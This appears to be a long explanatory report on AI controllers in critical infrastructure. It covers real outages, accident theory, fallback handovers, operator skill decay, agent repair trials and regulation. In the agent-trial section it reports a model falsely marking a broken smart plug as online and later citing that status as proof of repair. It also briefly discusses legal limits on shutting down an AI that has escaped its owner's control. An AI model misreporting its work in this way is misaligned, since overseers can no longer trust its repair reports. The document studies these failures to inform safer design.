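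That morning, engineers changed the access permissions of a database. The query that builds the list of features then returned duplicate rows, and the file containing the list doubled in size. The software on the receiving machines had a limit of 200 features, far above the 60 or so in normal use. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed instead of continuing with the previous file, and websites around the world returned errors.

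The engineers wrongly suspected an attack because the network failed and recovered every few minutes, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time. The network kept recovering at first because the permission change had reached only some of the database servers, so a good file could follow a bad one. It took about three hours to restore most traffic.

The engineers could have prevented this without understanding the model. The limit was sensible, but they had not given the program a safe way to handle a breach. Some customers were on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every visitor the score of a likely bot. Sites that blocked bots could therefore turn real people away. An operator would notice the crash much sooner than the wrong scores.

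A shared model can also link companies that have no physical connection. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue that shared models, software and data let failures spread along routes that maps of pipes and power lines do not show. For instance, if two separate utilities bought the same demand forecast, a bad update could mislead both on the same day. The paper provides a framework for thinking about these risks but doesn't measure how often such failures occur.

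### Normal accidents

People have long argued about whether good management can prevent cases like these. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He said these systems have *complex interactions*, meaning that their parts interact in ways that people did not plan and can't quickly understand. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that one event quickly follows another, with little slack and few substitutes.

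Perrow thought that complex interactions and tight coupling made contradictory demands. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for that, so it requires central control and drilled responses. He also warned that safety devices can add new interactions. Cloudflare's limit on the number of features is a small example.

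Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley replied with studies of organisations that seemed to avoid this outcome, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier's flight deck, the formal hierarchy runs routine work, but as the pace increases, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The crews also train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes. An organisation can therefore switch between centralised and decentralised control from one hour to the next, which Perrow had thought very hard.

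Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, and after an accident almost any system can look complex. The Berkeley group chose organisations because they were successful, so it could not show that others would succeed by copying them. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many close calls that he sided more with Perrow, although the absence of any accidental detonation seems to favour the Berkeley group.

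The San Francisco blackout doesn't fully fit either theory. Nearly every part worked as designed, as in a normal accident. But the overload was easy to understand, and anyone with an estimate of the request rate could have predicted it with a few lines of arithmetic. A company that rehearsed for large outages would probably have done so, which favours the Berkeley view. However, carrier crews launch and land aircraft by hand every day, and Bainbridge warned that operators lose this kind of practice to automation.

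Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling may be easier to follow. Smith has pressed for a stricter definition of the safe condition that a driverless car must reach when it can't continue, one that excludes pausing in an active lane. If cars could pull over by themselves while they wait for an answer, the queue would be just as long but do far less harm, because a car might delay its passenger by 19 minutes but wouldn't delay an ambulance.

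### Why some blackouts become enormous

Power grids are tightly coupled in the most literal way, because the current from a failed line moves to other lines within moments. Suppose each failure causes λ further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to an average total of

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ)

The total is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A heavily loaded grid has a higher λ because the surviving lines have less room for extra current. When λ is close to 1, a small increase in loading can turn a local fault into a regional one.

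Blackout records have the pattern one would expect from a grid that often runs near that point. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2004) examined 15 years of North American blackouts and found that their sizes roughly followed a power law. Suppose one blackout in ten is larger than 1,000 megawatts. Under a power law of plausible steepness, one in 100 is larger than 10,000 megawatts. Under an exponential distribution, only one in ten billion would be that large. An operator who used an exponential curve to extrapolate from small blackouts would conclude that the largest were practically impossible.

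This evidence comes from grids without learned controllers, but it affects how people should judge such controllers. A controller that saves money by running lines closer to their limits could cause fewer small outages and still raise λ. The French grid operator's simulated competition could not have shown this, because each run ended as soon as any customer lost power, so a blackout in one village received the same score as a nationwide one.

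The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, was a similar cascade, but it spread through rising voltage instead of overloaded lines. As the voltage rose, protective devices with fixed thresholds disconnected power plants. Some of those plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and disconnected more. The Spanish government's inquiry and the expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, both traced the collapse to inadequate voltage control, and neither identified AI as a cause.

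### The outages of November 2026

The same caution applies to a run of American outages in November 2026, which many people suspected AI of causing. Present evidence does not establish that an AI system caused any of them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the explanations. Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11 because of a hidden defect in a network fix, and the company said AI and agents were not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Flights across the country stopped for more than four hours on November 13. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that work to replace copper wire with optical fibre had flooded an older aviation network with data.

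Officials and the companies found no sign that the events were connected. The research chief of Downdetector, which collects outage reports from the public, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). Coincidences of this size are less unusual than they seem. If large outages happened independently about once a week on average, four or more would fall in the same week roughly once a year. Still, the explanations are short and come from the organisations that failed. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that no one had fully explained anything.

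AI does have an indirect link to one case. It had recently helped find serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said an internal network at the National Security Agency went down because some systems did not restart properly after such repairs. Arun Sundararajan, also of New York University, observes that detecting flaws has improved dramatically, but correcting them has not sped up to match.

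Software flaws can form the same kind of queue as the robotaxis. If AI finds flaws faster than people can test the repairs, staff can either let the list grow and leave systems open to attack, or test less and break more systems.

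## Can operators switch the AI off and restore service?

Switching off a learned controller leaves the plant in whatever state the controller's decisions produced. This is seldom dangerous in a chiller plant, because the older fixed rules can take over, as they did in Google's cooling trials. On a power grid, generation has to match demand from one second to the next, so if operators switch off the software that balances the two, something else has to take over immediately. An aircraft has to keep flying after its controller is switched off, and a driverless car that stops wherever it is can block an ambulance, as one of Waymo's did in San Francisco.

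Switching the controller off is itself dangerous if the fallback takes longer to start working than the plant can stay within its limits with nothing in control. The chiller plant with the cold-water tank has 20 minutes. The X-29 aircraft, by the formula for unstable plants, would have had less than a second to correct a deviation that began at 1% of the recoverable limit. When the fallback is too slow, engineers need one that is already running, or a way to bring the plant to a safer condition first, such as having cars pull over before their software stops.

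Sometimes the people who want to stop an AI system can't switch it off themselves. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its owner's control. If the companies refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court. Backup power is another obstacle, since it kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. An operator with a physical switch beside the chillers is in a much better position, but only if the fallback works.

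### A handover, step by step

In 2009, the autopilot on Air France flight 447 detected faulty readings from an airspeed sensor over the Atlantic and soon handed control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft and crashed. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the accident report, which lists the lack of any training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause. The autopilot was not a learning system, and disconnecting was a reasonable response to bad data. But it left the crew with an aircraft that was hard to fly and very little time to work out what was wrong.

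A good handover starts with detecting that it is needed. Software can easily detect when a controller breaks a constraint or fails to send a command. Plausible but wrong commands are harder to detect, and the later someone notices them, the worse the plant's condition will be when the fallback takes over.

The fallback then needs information about that state, including facts that no sensor measures. Suppose a chiller stopped four minutes ago and must stay off for another six. If the learned controller kept the only record of this, the fallback may order a restart that damages the compressor. The fallback should therefore keep its own copy of such information while it is idle. Copying data doesn't change the physical state, though. If the learned controller has run down the tank, the fallback may start with only four minutes of cold water.

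The next danger is a sudden jump in commands. Suppose the fallback is a simple loop that sets a valve by the rule

opening (%) = 10 × error (°C) + stored correction

where the stored correction comes from the loop's integral part. The learned controller is holding the valve at 70%, and the water is half a degree too warm. The fallback last ran in the morning, when its stored correction was 40. If it takes over unchanged, it will set the valve to 10 × 0.5 + 40 = 45%, which cuts the cooling just when the water is already too warm. If the loop has instead kept adding up errors all day without any control over the valve, its stored correction may be in the hundreds, and it will open the valve fully.

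To avoid both jumps, engineers set the stored correction to 65 at the moment of the switch, so the first command is 70%. They call this *bumpless transfer*. But the fallback then starts from the learned controller's last command, even if that command was wrong. If the learned controller failed with the valve at 5%, the fallback will begin at 5% and correct it only gradually, even though the plant may need a sudden change.

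The fallback may have to run for longer than planned and in worse conditions. A heat wave that the learned controller cannot handle also puts the fallback under its heaviest load. Operators can reduce that load, for example by cutting the cooling to offices so that a clinic stays cool, but they need to have decided beforehand which areas lose cooling first.

Switching back to the learned controller is a second handover, and each handover disturbs the plant. Before returning control, staff can run the controller in shadow mode and compare its proposed setpoints with the fallback's. They can then make the switch on a mild day.

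### The resilience curve

Engineers describe a failure and its repair with a *resilience curve*, which plots the level of service over time. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, use a common version called the resilience trapezoid. Service starts at its normal level, falls, stays low for a while, and then climbs back. If *Q*(*t*) is the share of normal service at time *t*, the lost service is

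∫ (1 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*

If the fall and recovery are both straight lines, this is the depth of the drop multiplied by (half the time spent falling + the time at the bottom + half the time spent recovering).

Suppose the chiller plant's controller fails at noon. Cooling drops from 100% to 40% of what the building needs over half an hour. It stays there for two hours while the staff look for the fault, then takes another four hours to return to normal. The recovery time is 6.5 hours, and the lost service is

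0.6 × (0.25 + 2 + 2) = 2.55 hours

The building has lost as much cooling as if the plant had stopped completely for about two and a half hours.

The formula can also be used to compare improvements. In this example, finding the fault an hour sooner would save 0.6 hours of service. A fallback that held cooling at 70% instead of 40% would halve the loss to about 1.3 hours, even if every step took just as long. Eliminating the entire two-hour search would save 1.2 hours, slightly less than the better fallback would.

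A single total can hide important differences. Losing 10% of cooling for 25.5 hours also comes to 2.55 hours, but a hospital would much prefer that to losing all cooling for about two and a half hours. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez deal with part of this problem by giving critical devices larger weights. In their formula for the recovery phase, *Q* is the total weight of the devices in the right state divided by the total weight of all devices. In a home with a total weight of 10, losing a fridge with a weight of 3 reduces service to 70%, while losing a television with a weight of 1 reduces it to 90%.

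### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Restoring service can take much longer than fixing the original fault, as it did in the October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The outage involved ordinary automation and no machine learning. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes. The original fault accounts for only the first 2 hours and 52 minutes.

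DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program writes plans for which machines should answer requests to it, and three copies of a second program put those plans into the internet's address records. That night, one of the copies ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the database's main address, another copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the database in that region.

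AWS ran three copies for resilience, but the deletion left the records in a state that none of the copies could update, so people had to correct the records by hand. They identified the problem within 50 minutes, but had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue. They restored the records at 2:25 a.m.

The next problem came from the software that manages Amazon's physical servers. It has to keep renewing a *lease* on each server, and it can't start new virtual machines on a server without one. Leases had been running out during the database failure. When the database returned, the software tried to re-establish them across the whole region, but the work took so long that requests timed out and joined the queue again, which AWS calls congestive collapse.

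Suppose, for example, that the software can handle 100 requests a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. If 5,000 arrive together, the software completes the first 1,000. The other 4,000 expire and are sent again as new requests, which join the back of the queue. The software still has to work through the expired requests first, which takes 40 minutes, and by then the new ones have expired too. The software stays fully busy but completes no more requests. If someone lets in only 100 requests a minute, it finishes all 5,000 in 50 minutes.

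AWS's engineers had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. After trying several other measures, they limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected management machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

By then a backlog of network settings had built up. New machines came into service before their settings arrived, so they failed automatic health checks and then passed the next ones, and the software kept removing working machines and putting them back. This overloaded the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed even more capacity. The engineers detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. and switched the failover off at 9:36. That brought the healthy machines back and stopped the extra connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., about 20 minutes after the server systems had recovered.

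This was a good handover, although it took 2 hours and 44 minutes to begin. Switching the automation off was safe because the machines it had removed were working. The engineers also waited until the cause of the false alarms had gone before they switched it back on. During the four and a half hours it was off, a real failure would presumably have needed a person to respond.

AWS's customer support site moved to another region as designed, but one of its subsystems then blocked legitimate users. The site was designed to bypass that subsystem if its responses failed, but the subsystem returned invalid ones instead. A plant's fallback has the same weakness if it takes over only when the learned controller stops responding.

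Some customers waited longer than 14 hours and 32 minutes for full recovery. AWS finished restoring the last affected clusters of its Redshift data warehouse at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than 28 hours after the outage began. Afterwards it kept the address automation switched off worldwide until engineers could fix it, and began building tests of the server recovery process. It had already been testing whether the system could operate at large scale, but evidently those tests had not covered recovery from this kind of failure.

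### Whether people can still run the plant by hand

AWS's engineers had to invent a procedure during the outage. Bainbridge warned that automation takes away the practice people need for such work. The best evidence on this comes from aviation, where the automation does not learn.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even though only two said they ever practised without any automatic aids. They were much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the navigation computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error.

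The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the system that normally warns pilots of such failures. When the altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but the researchers did not see five of them compare it with the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In another test, all the airspeed readings were wrong, as some had been on Flight 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

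For a plant, this suggests that after years of automation, operators may still know how to turn the valves but struggle to work out which ones to turn. The study has no measurements of the pilots from before they used automation, so it can't show how much skill they lost. Pilots whose minds wandered more in the simulator made more navigation errors. This may mean that following the automation closely preserves skill, or simply that some pilots concentrate better.

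Other studies also suggest that skill depends on recent practice. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports that 30 airline pilots who flew basic manoeuvres without automation performed below the standard for their licence. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The two groups may differ in other ways, but long experience alone did not preserve the long-haul pilots' manual skill.

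How quickly people forget depends on the task. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combines many earlier studies, estimates that after about six and a half months without using a skill, people lose half the accuracy they gained in training, and after about 13 months, half the speed. An operator who practises running the plant by hand once a year could lose much of that accuracy between sessions.

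Even short refresher training can slow the loss. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 people to run a simulated industrial process and compared three kinds of refresher: practising the task, being tested on it, and rehearsing it mentally. Mental rehearsal would be the easiest to fit into a shift because it needs neither the plant nor a simulator.

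But practice on the wrong problems may not help. In Casner's study, pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suggest that airline training repeats a few familiar failures. Operators who practise only for a sensor that stops working may be similarly unprepared for one whose readings gradually become inaccurate.

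Pilots also avoid practising manual flying on real flights for fear of triggering alerts in the airline's flight-data monitoring, according to Halldale's trade-press report *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). Most of those surveyed thought simulator training was not enough. A plant operator could face similar pressure if managers ask why energy use rose on the day the controller was off.

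A plant with a safe fallback can schedule days to run on it instead of the AI. If the learned controller saves 10% of the energy, using the fallback for one day in 30 costs about 0.3% of the bill. These days give the staff practice and show whether the switch still works. Some of them should be hot days, because a test in mild weather doesn't show whether the fallback can handle heat.

### A disputed warning from medicine

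Few studies have measured people's skill after they have worked with machine learning. One of them looked at colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not on others.

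The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months or so before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months afterwards. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

Critics have offered several other explanations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with such long careers could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,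 notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds the season and general trends over time as possible causes, and calls the result an early signal.

Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI and in 30.0% after it was removed. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%. The uncertainty range for that change excludes a drop as large as the one in the Polish study, although the Polish study counted different growths.

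Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, affecting doctors while they switch between working with and without AI and ending once the AI is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) counts against this, because it reports on a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years and saw no decline in detection in the procedures done without it.

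So the Polish result may be real, but it does not establish that AI erodes skill. It is also an imperfect guide to control rooms, because the doctors still examined patients themselves every day, whereas an operator whose plant runs on a learned controller may stop doing the task altogether. Any loss of skill could well be greater in control rooms, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### Letting AI agents do the repairs

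If operators are out of practice, an AI agent might restore the service for them. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested this on a small scale in November 2026. They connected agents to Home Assistant, a program that runs in millions of homes, and simulated power cuts in a house full of virtual devices. The agent had to charge an electric car before the cut and keep critical devices running on the car's battery during it. Afterwards, it had to return every device to its earlier state, even though some came back switched off, with the wrong setting or not at all.

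The researchers tested nine language models in 15 versions of the situation, each with four hours' warning, one hour's warning and no warning. They repeated every test with instructions written by an automatic optimiser, for a total of 810 runs. With the original instructions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed 96% of the faults and Qwen3.8-27B fixed 94%, but GPT-5 nano fixed only 20%. gpt-oss-20b fixed 37% with the original instructions and 4% with the optimised ones.

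With those instructions, Qwen also left more charge in the car (28% instead of 20%) but met only 62% of the critical devices' demand for power, down from 84%. Critical devices in these homes could include breathing machines, so an operator would want to know about this trade-off before adopting the instructions.

Some individual mistakes were more worrying than the averages. Given four hours' warning of a power cut, gpt-oss-20b turned off the fridge, which was labelled as critical. GPT-5 nano responded to a disaster alert by starting to write a bug report. GPT-5 mini could not reconnect a television's smart plug, so it sent a message that marked the plug as online, and later used that status as evidence that the plug was working.

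These were mostly small models by the standards of late 2026, though Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez describe them as medium to large. The strongest models would probably fix more faults. The simulated home was also far simpler than a grid or a cloud network, so the percentages poorly predict how agents would do there.

The false status matters even for a much better agent. If an outage causes 100 faults and the agent fixes 94, people can manage the other six if they know which ones they are. But if the agent has marked the six broken devices as online, people may have to check all 100. Engineers can guard against this by confirming each repair with a measurement that the agent can't alter, such as the electricity the plug is drawing.

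An agent also has to keep working during the outage. A home that has lost its internet connection can't reach a model in a distant data centre. Qwen3.8-27B needs only about 14 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a home computer with a battery. A larger plant would need to give its repair agent a separate power supply and a separate connection to the equipment, and test both with the main systems switched off.

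## What do standards and laws require operators to show?

Few rules require a company that has tested its fallback to show anyone the results. Some documents covering AI in infrastructure are binding laws, but most are voluntary, and many of the duties they set out fall on the software's developers rather than on the operators who use it to run a plant.

### A specification for handing over control

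The most direct attempt to define control over an AI system is *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, known as TS 8200. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Under TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if it can show a supervisor enough of its state for the supervisor to control it, and can accept and carry out the supervisor's instructions. The supervisor can be a person or another program, so an automatic monitor that switches a chiller plant to its fallback would count.

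These conditions resemble Kalman's observability and controllability, but there is no equation for checking them. Designers instead divide the system's operation into states that last long enough to test and that qualified people can observe. They can classify each state by whether it is safe and, separately, by whether the system is working as specified. A chiller plant that has reverted to its old rules is safe but not working as specified, because its learned controller is no longer running it. If the controller has met every limit it was given but left only four minutes of cold water in the tank, the plant is working as specified but may well be unsafe.

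ISO/IEC count uncertain states as unsafe, a useful rule for people who only partly understand their plant. They also concede that designers can't list every state of a system that uses deep learning, because its possible outputs can't be fully determined in advance.

TS 8200 splits a transfer of control into two steps. One party releases the *control points*, such as the command to a valve, and another takes them over. If the learned controller releases the valve 20 seconds before the fallback takes over, nothing commands it in between. If the fallback takes over too early, both command it at once. Designers should estimate how much time, energy and other resources a transfer takes, and plan for uncertainty on both sides.

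ISO/IEC ask only that a transfer of control happen within "reasonable" limits. A company can set a specific number instead. For the chiller plant, that number depends on how long its cold water lasts.

For verification, the specification covers functional tests, which check whether a command does what it should, and non-functional tests, which assess qualities such as speed. Validation then checks whether the control is adequate for its purpose, and can include a retrospective check. The annexes give examples of the documents these steps should produce. A customer or auditor could ask for them, but no authority automatically receives them.

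### Safety functions around the AI

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. The basic standard, IEC 61508, requires designers to set a target for how often each protective function may fail. At the second of its four levels, a function that acts only occasionally must fail on fewer than one demand in 100. The standard assumes that engineers specify the software's behaviour in advance, and it advises against AI-based fault correction at all but the lowest level.

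A newer ISO/IEC report, TR 5469, deals directly with machine learning, but it offers advice rather than requirements. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, point out that one approach in the report is to put non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. The report also sorts AI technologies into those that engineers can assure with existing safety standards, those that need other known methods to fill the gaps, and those for which no adequate methods exist yet.

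A separate safety function allows engineers to calculate risk without understanding the network. Under IEC 61508, they can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good its record. Suppose a learned controller lets the pressure in a compressor rise dangerously once every 11 years, and an independent pressure switch fails to stop the compressor one time in 100. An accident should then happen about once in 1,100 years. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need about 300 tests without a failure to support the one-in-100 figure for the switch.

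The multiplication is valid only if the controller and the switch fail independently. If both read the same sensor, one fault can disable both, and the accident rate may be close to that sensor's failure rate.

### Advice from the security agencies

*Operational technology* (OT) is the computing equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, have written guidance with seven partner agencies on putting AI into OT. The guidance's four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether the plant needs it, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafes.

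The agencies recommend limiting how far AI can control equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI changes the control logic itself, they say companies should add points where a crossed threshold or a reading from another sensor triggers human intervention. They also think language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions.

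Testing should start on equipment built for the purpose, then move to realistic systems with real hardware before it reaches the live plant. Companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's output has to be before the plant returns to non-AI control, and their incident plans should include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. The agencies also warn that staff may lose their manual skills, and suggest training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses.

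The agencies' advice is sensible but contains few numbers. One sample assessment, for software that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, sets a target of 25% less downtime but requires only that false alarms be "rare". If a generator has one real fault in 1,000 days and the software raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days, operators will get about ten false alarms for each real fault. Elsewhere, the agencies tell companies to compare false alarms with the number of real faults, which would reveal this problem.

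The agencies say that all of the guidance is voluntary, so a company that follows it does not have to show its results to anyone except its own managers.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for infrastructure because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

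Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption covers whole product types, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a controller in November 2027 can still sell identical units to private companies in 2029 without meeting the new duties. It is unclear whether a controller that its developers retrain every day still has the same design.

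Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the oversight duty, requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it. It must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
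- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints it cannot override.

Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The provider records in technical documentation how it has met these duties, and national authorities can examine that documentation. For infrastructure, the provider normally assesses compliance itself, because only biometric systems among these stand-alone uses can need an outside assessor.

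### Which controllers the Act covers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would leave many learned controllers out of the high-risk category. The draft counts an AI system as high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and is used by a company that its government has formally identified as critical. It excludes software that merely optimises cost or efficiency. An AI-controlled fire alarm in a cloud computing centre would therefore be high-risk, but software that predicts network load would not.

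Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It lists software that detects the need for maintenance as a safety function if skipping the maintenance could directly lead to harm, but it excludes predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines because other safeguards remain. Yet it counts a translation tool for transport staff as high-risk.

District cooling is in scope. For example, a company identified as critical by its government might supply cold water to a hospital and use a learned controller to choose setpoints that save energy. The draft would probably exclude the controller, since its purpose is efficiency. But the July regulation also treats an AI system as a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety", even if its purpose is to improve performance. The controller might well meet that test if a bad setpoint could leave operating theatres without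 cooling.

Unlike the regulation, the draft is not law. This matters for infrastructure because the draft treats a loss of service as less serious than physical damage, and grids and cooling plants often do harm through loss of service. In a companion document, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

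A provider can't avoid the rules by adding a person who approves each decision, because under the draft, human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

### Grid and nuclear regulators

North American grid and nuclear rules are also binding, but they depend on what a system does, not the technology it uses. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) classifies grid computer systems as high, medium or low impact. Its cybersecurity rules focus on systems whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes, so they would cover many learned real-time controllers but probably not a system that forecasts tomorrow's demand.

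Some of these rules require companies to test their recovery plans. They must test the plans for high- and medium-impact systems at least every 15 months, though a tabletop discussion is enough. For high-impact systems, they must also carry out a practical exercise at least every 36 months. None of this evidence shows whether a controller makes good decisions, because the rules concern security.

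The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long dealt with software too complex to verify completely. Nuclear plants replaced circuit boards with small computers in the early 2010s, according to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing that the International Society of Automation published but did not adopt as its official position. Some of the new programs were well over 20,000 lines, the length some engineers considered the limit for formal proof, so applicants offered performance tests to the NRC instead. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 suggest that this limit has since risen.

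In 2024 the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published a joint paper on AI in nuclear plants. The paper discusses scaling scrutiny to the AI's autonomy and the consequences of a failure, but it created no new requirements. The 2025 briefing says the lack of regulatory guidance makes companies hesitate to invest. New York's inventory of AI used by utilities doesn't fill this gap, because it lists uses without showing that anyone can control the AI.

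### Two ways to divide authority

The briefing proposes a "bright line" for industrial control, based on the kind of AI and how critical the equipment is. In the most critical systems, such as a nuclear plant's safety systems, generative AI may only advise a person, who makes the decision. Other machine learning may act alone, even in these systems. The briefing's table puts the line just below the most critical systems, but it also requires a human decision at the middle level, so generative AI has some freedom to act only in the least critical systems.

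Sharma and Pursiainen instead propose four modes of oversight, depending on the task. The AI acts without routine supervision when people are too slow, as in balancing loads within milliseconds. In steady operation, it acts while a person watches and can override it. A person must approve each high-consequence decision, such as how to restore service. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits within which the AI works.

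The two proposals agree on some cases and conflict on others:

| Invented case | Four modes | Bright line |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model disconnects a critical line within milliseconds | Acts alone | Acts alone |
| A trained model reconnects critical lines after a blackout | Person approves | May act alone |
| A language-model agent plans that reconnection | Person approves | Person approves |
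| A language-model agent adjusts settings at a plant of medium importance in steady operation | Person watches | Person approves |

The briefing argues that machine learning can be trusted because it can be deterministic. Determinism makes a test repeatable, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to an untested input. Many of the first models in the cooling trials were accurate on old data, but their outputs didn't depend on the actions they were supposed to evaluate. Language models' outputs vary partly because developers build in randomness, and removing it would not improve an agent's plan.

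One of the briefing's own hypothetical cases counts against the bright line, because a failure occurs even though the forecasting model is a permitted kind and a person makes the final decision. A machine-learning model overestimates how much power a charging station can draw, an AI assistant recommends limits based on that forecast, and an operator accepts them. The power line feeding the station then overloads and disconnects. The remedy in the hypothetical is to add software that checks the limits against live grid data.

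The four modes fit the evidence on timing better, because they account for whether a person could act fast enough. But they assign people to watch steady operation, when attention fades. Plants may also have to switch between modes, and each handover can go wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that stress and overload impair human judgement in a crisis, and call for substantial investment in simulation and exercises. They give no measurements of how well operators perform in each mode.

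### Whether anyone must prove that supervision works

Critics object that a rule can require a human supervisor without requiring evidence that the supervisor can succeed, and this is largely true of the AI Act. Article 14 requires the provider to enable people to notice faults and intervene, but sets no time limit for doing so and no minimum success rate. The 2026 amendment also softened the duty to train staff, so companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not "guarantee any specific level" of it.

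The word "effectively" could still come to require more. The Act requires providers to choose measures and thresholds in advance and test high-risk systems against them. An authority could reasonably ask that some of these cover the people supervising the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works.

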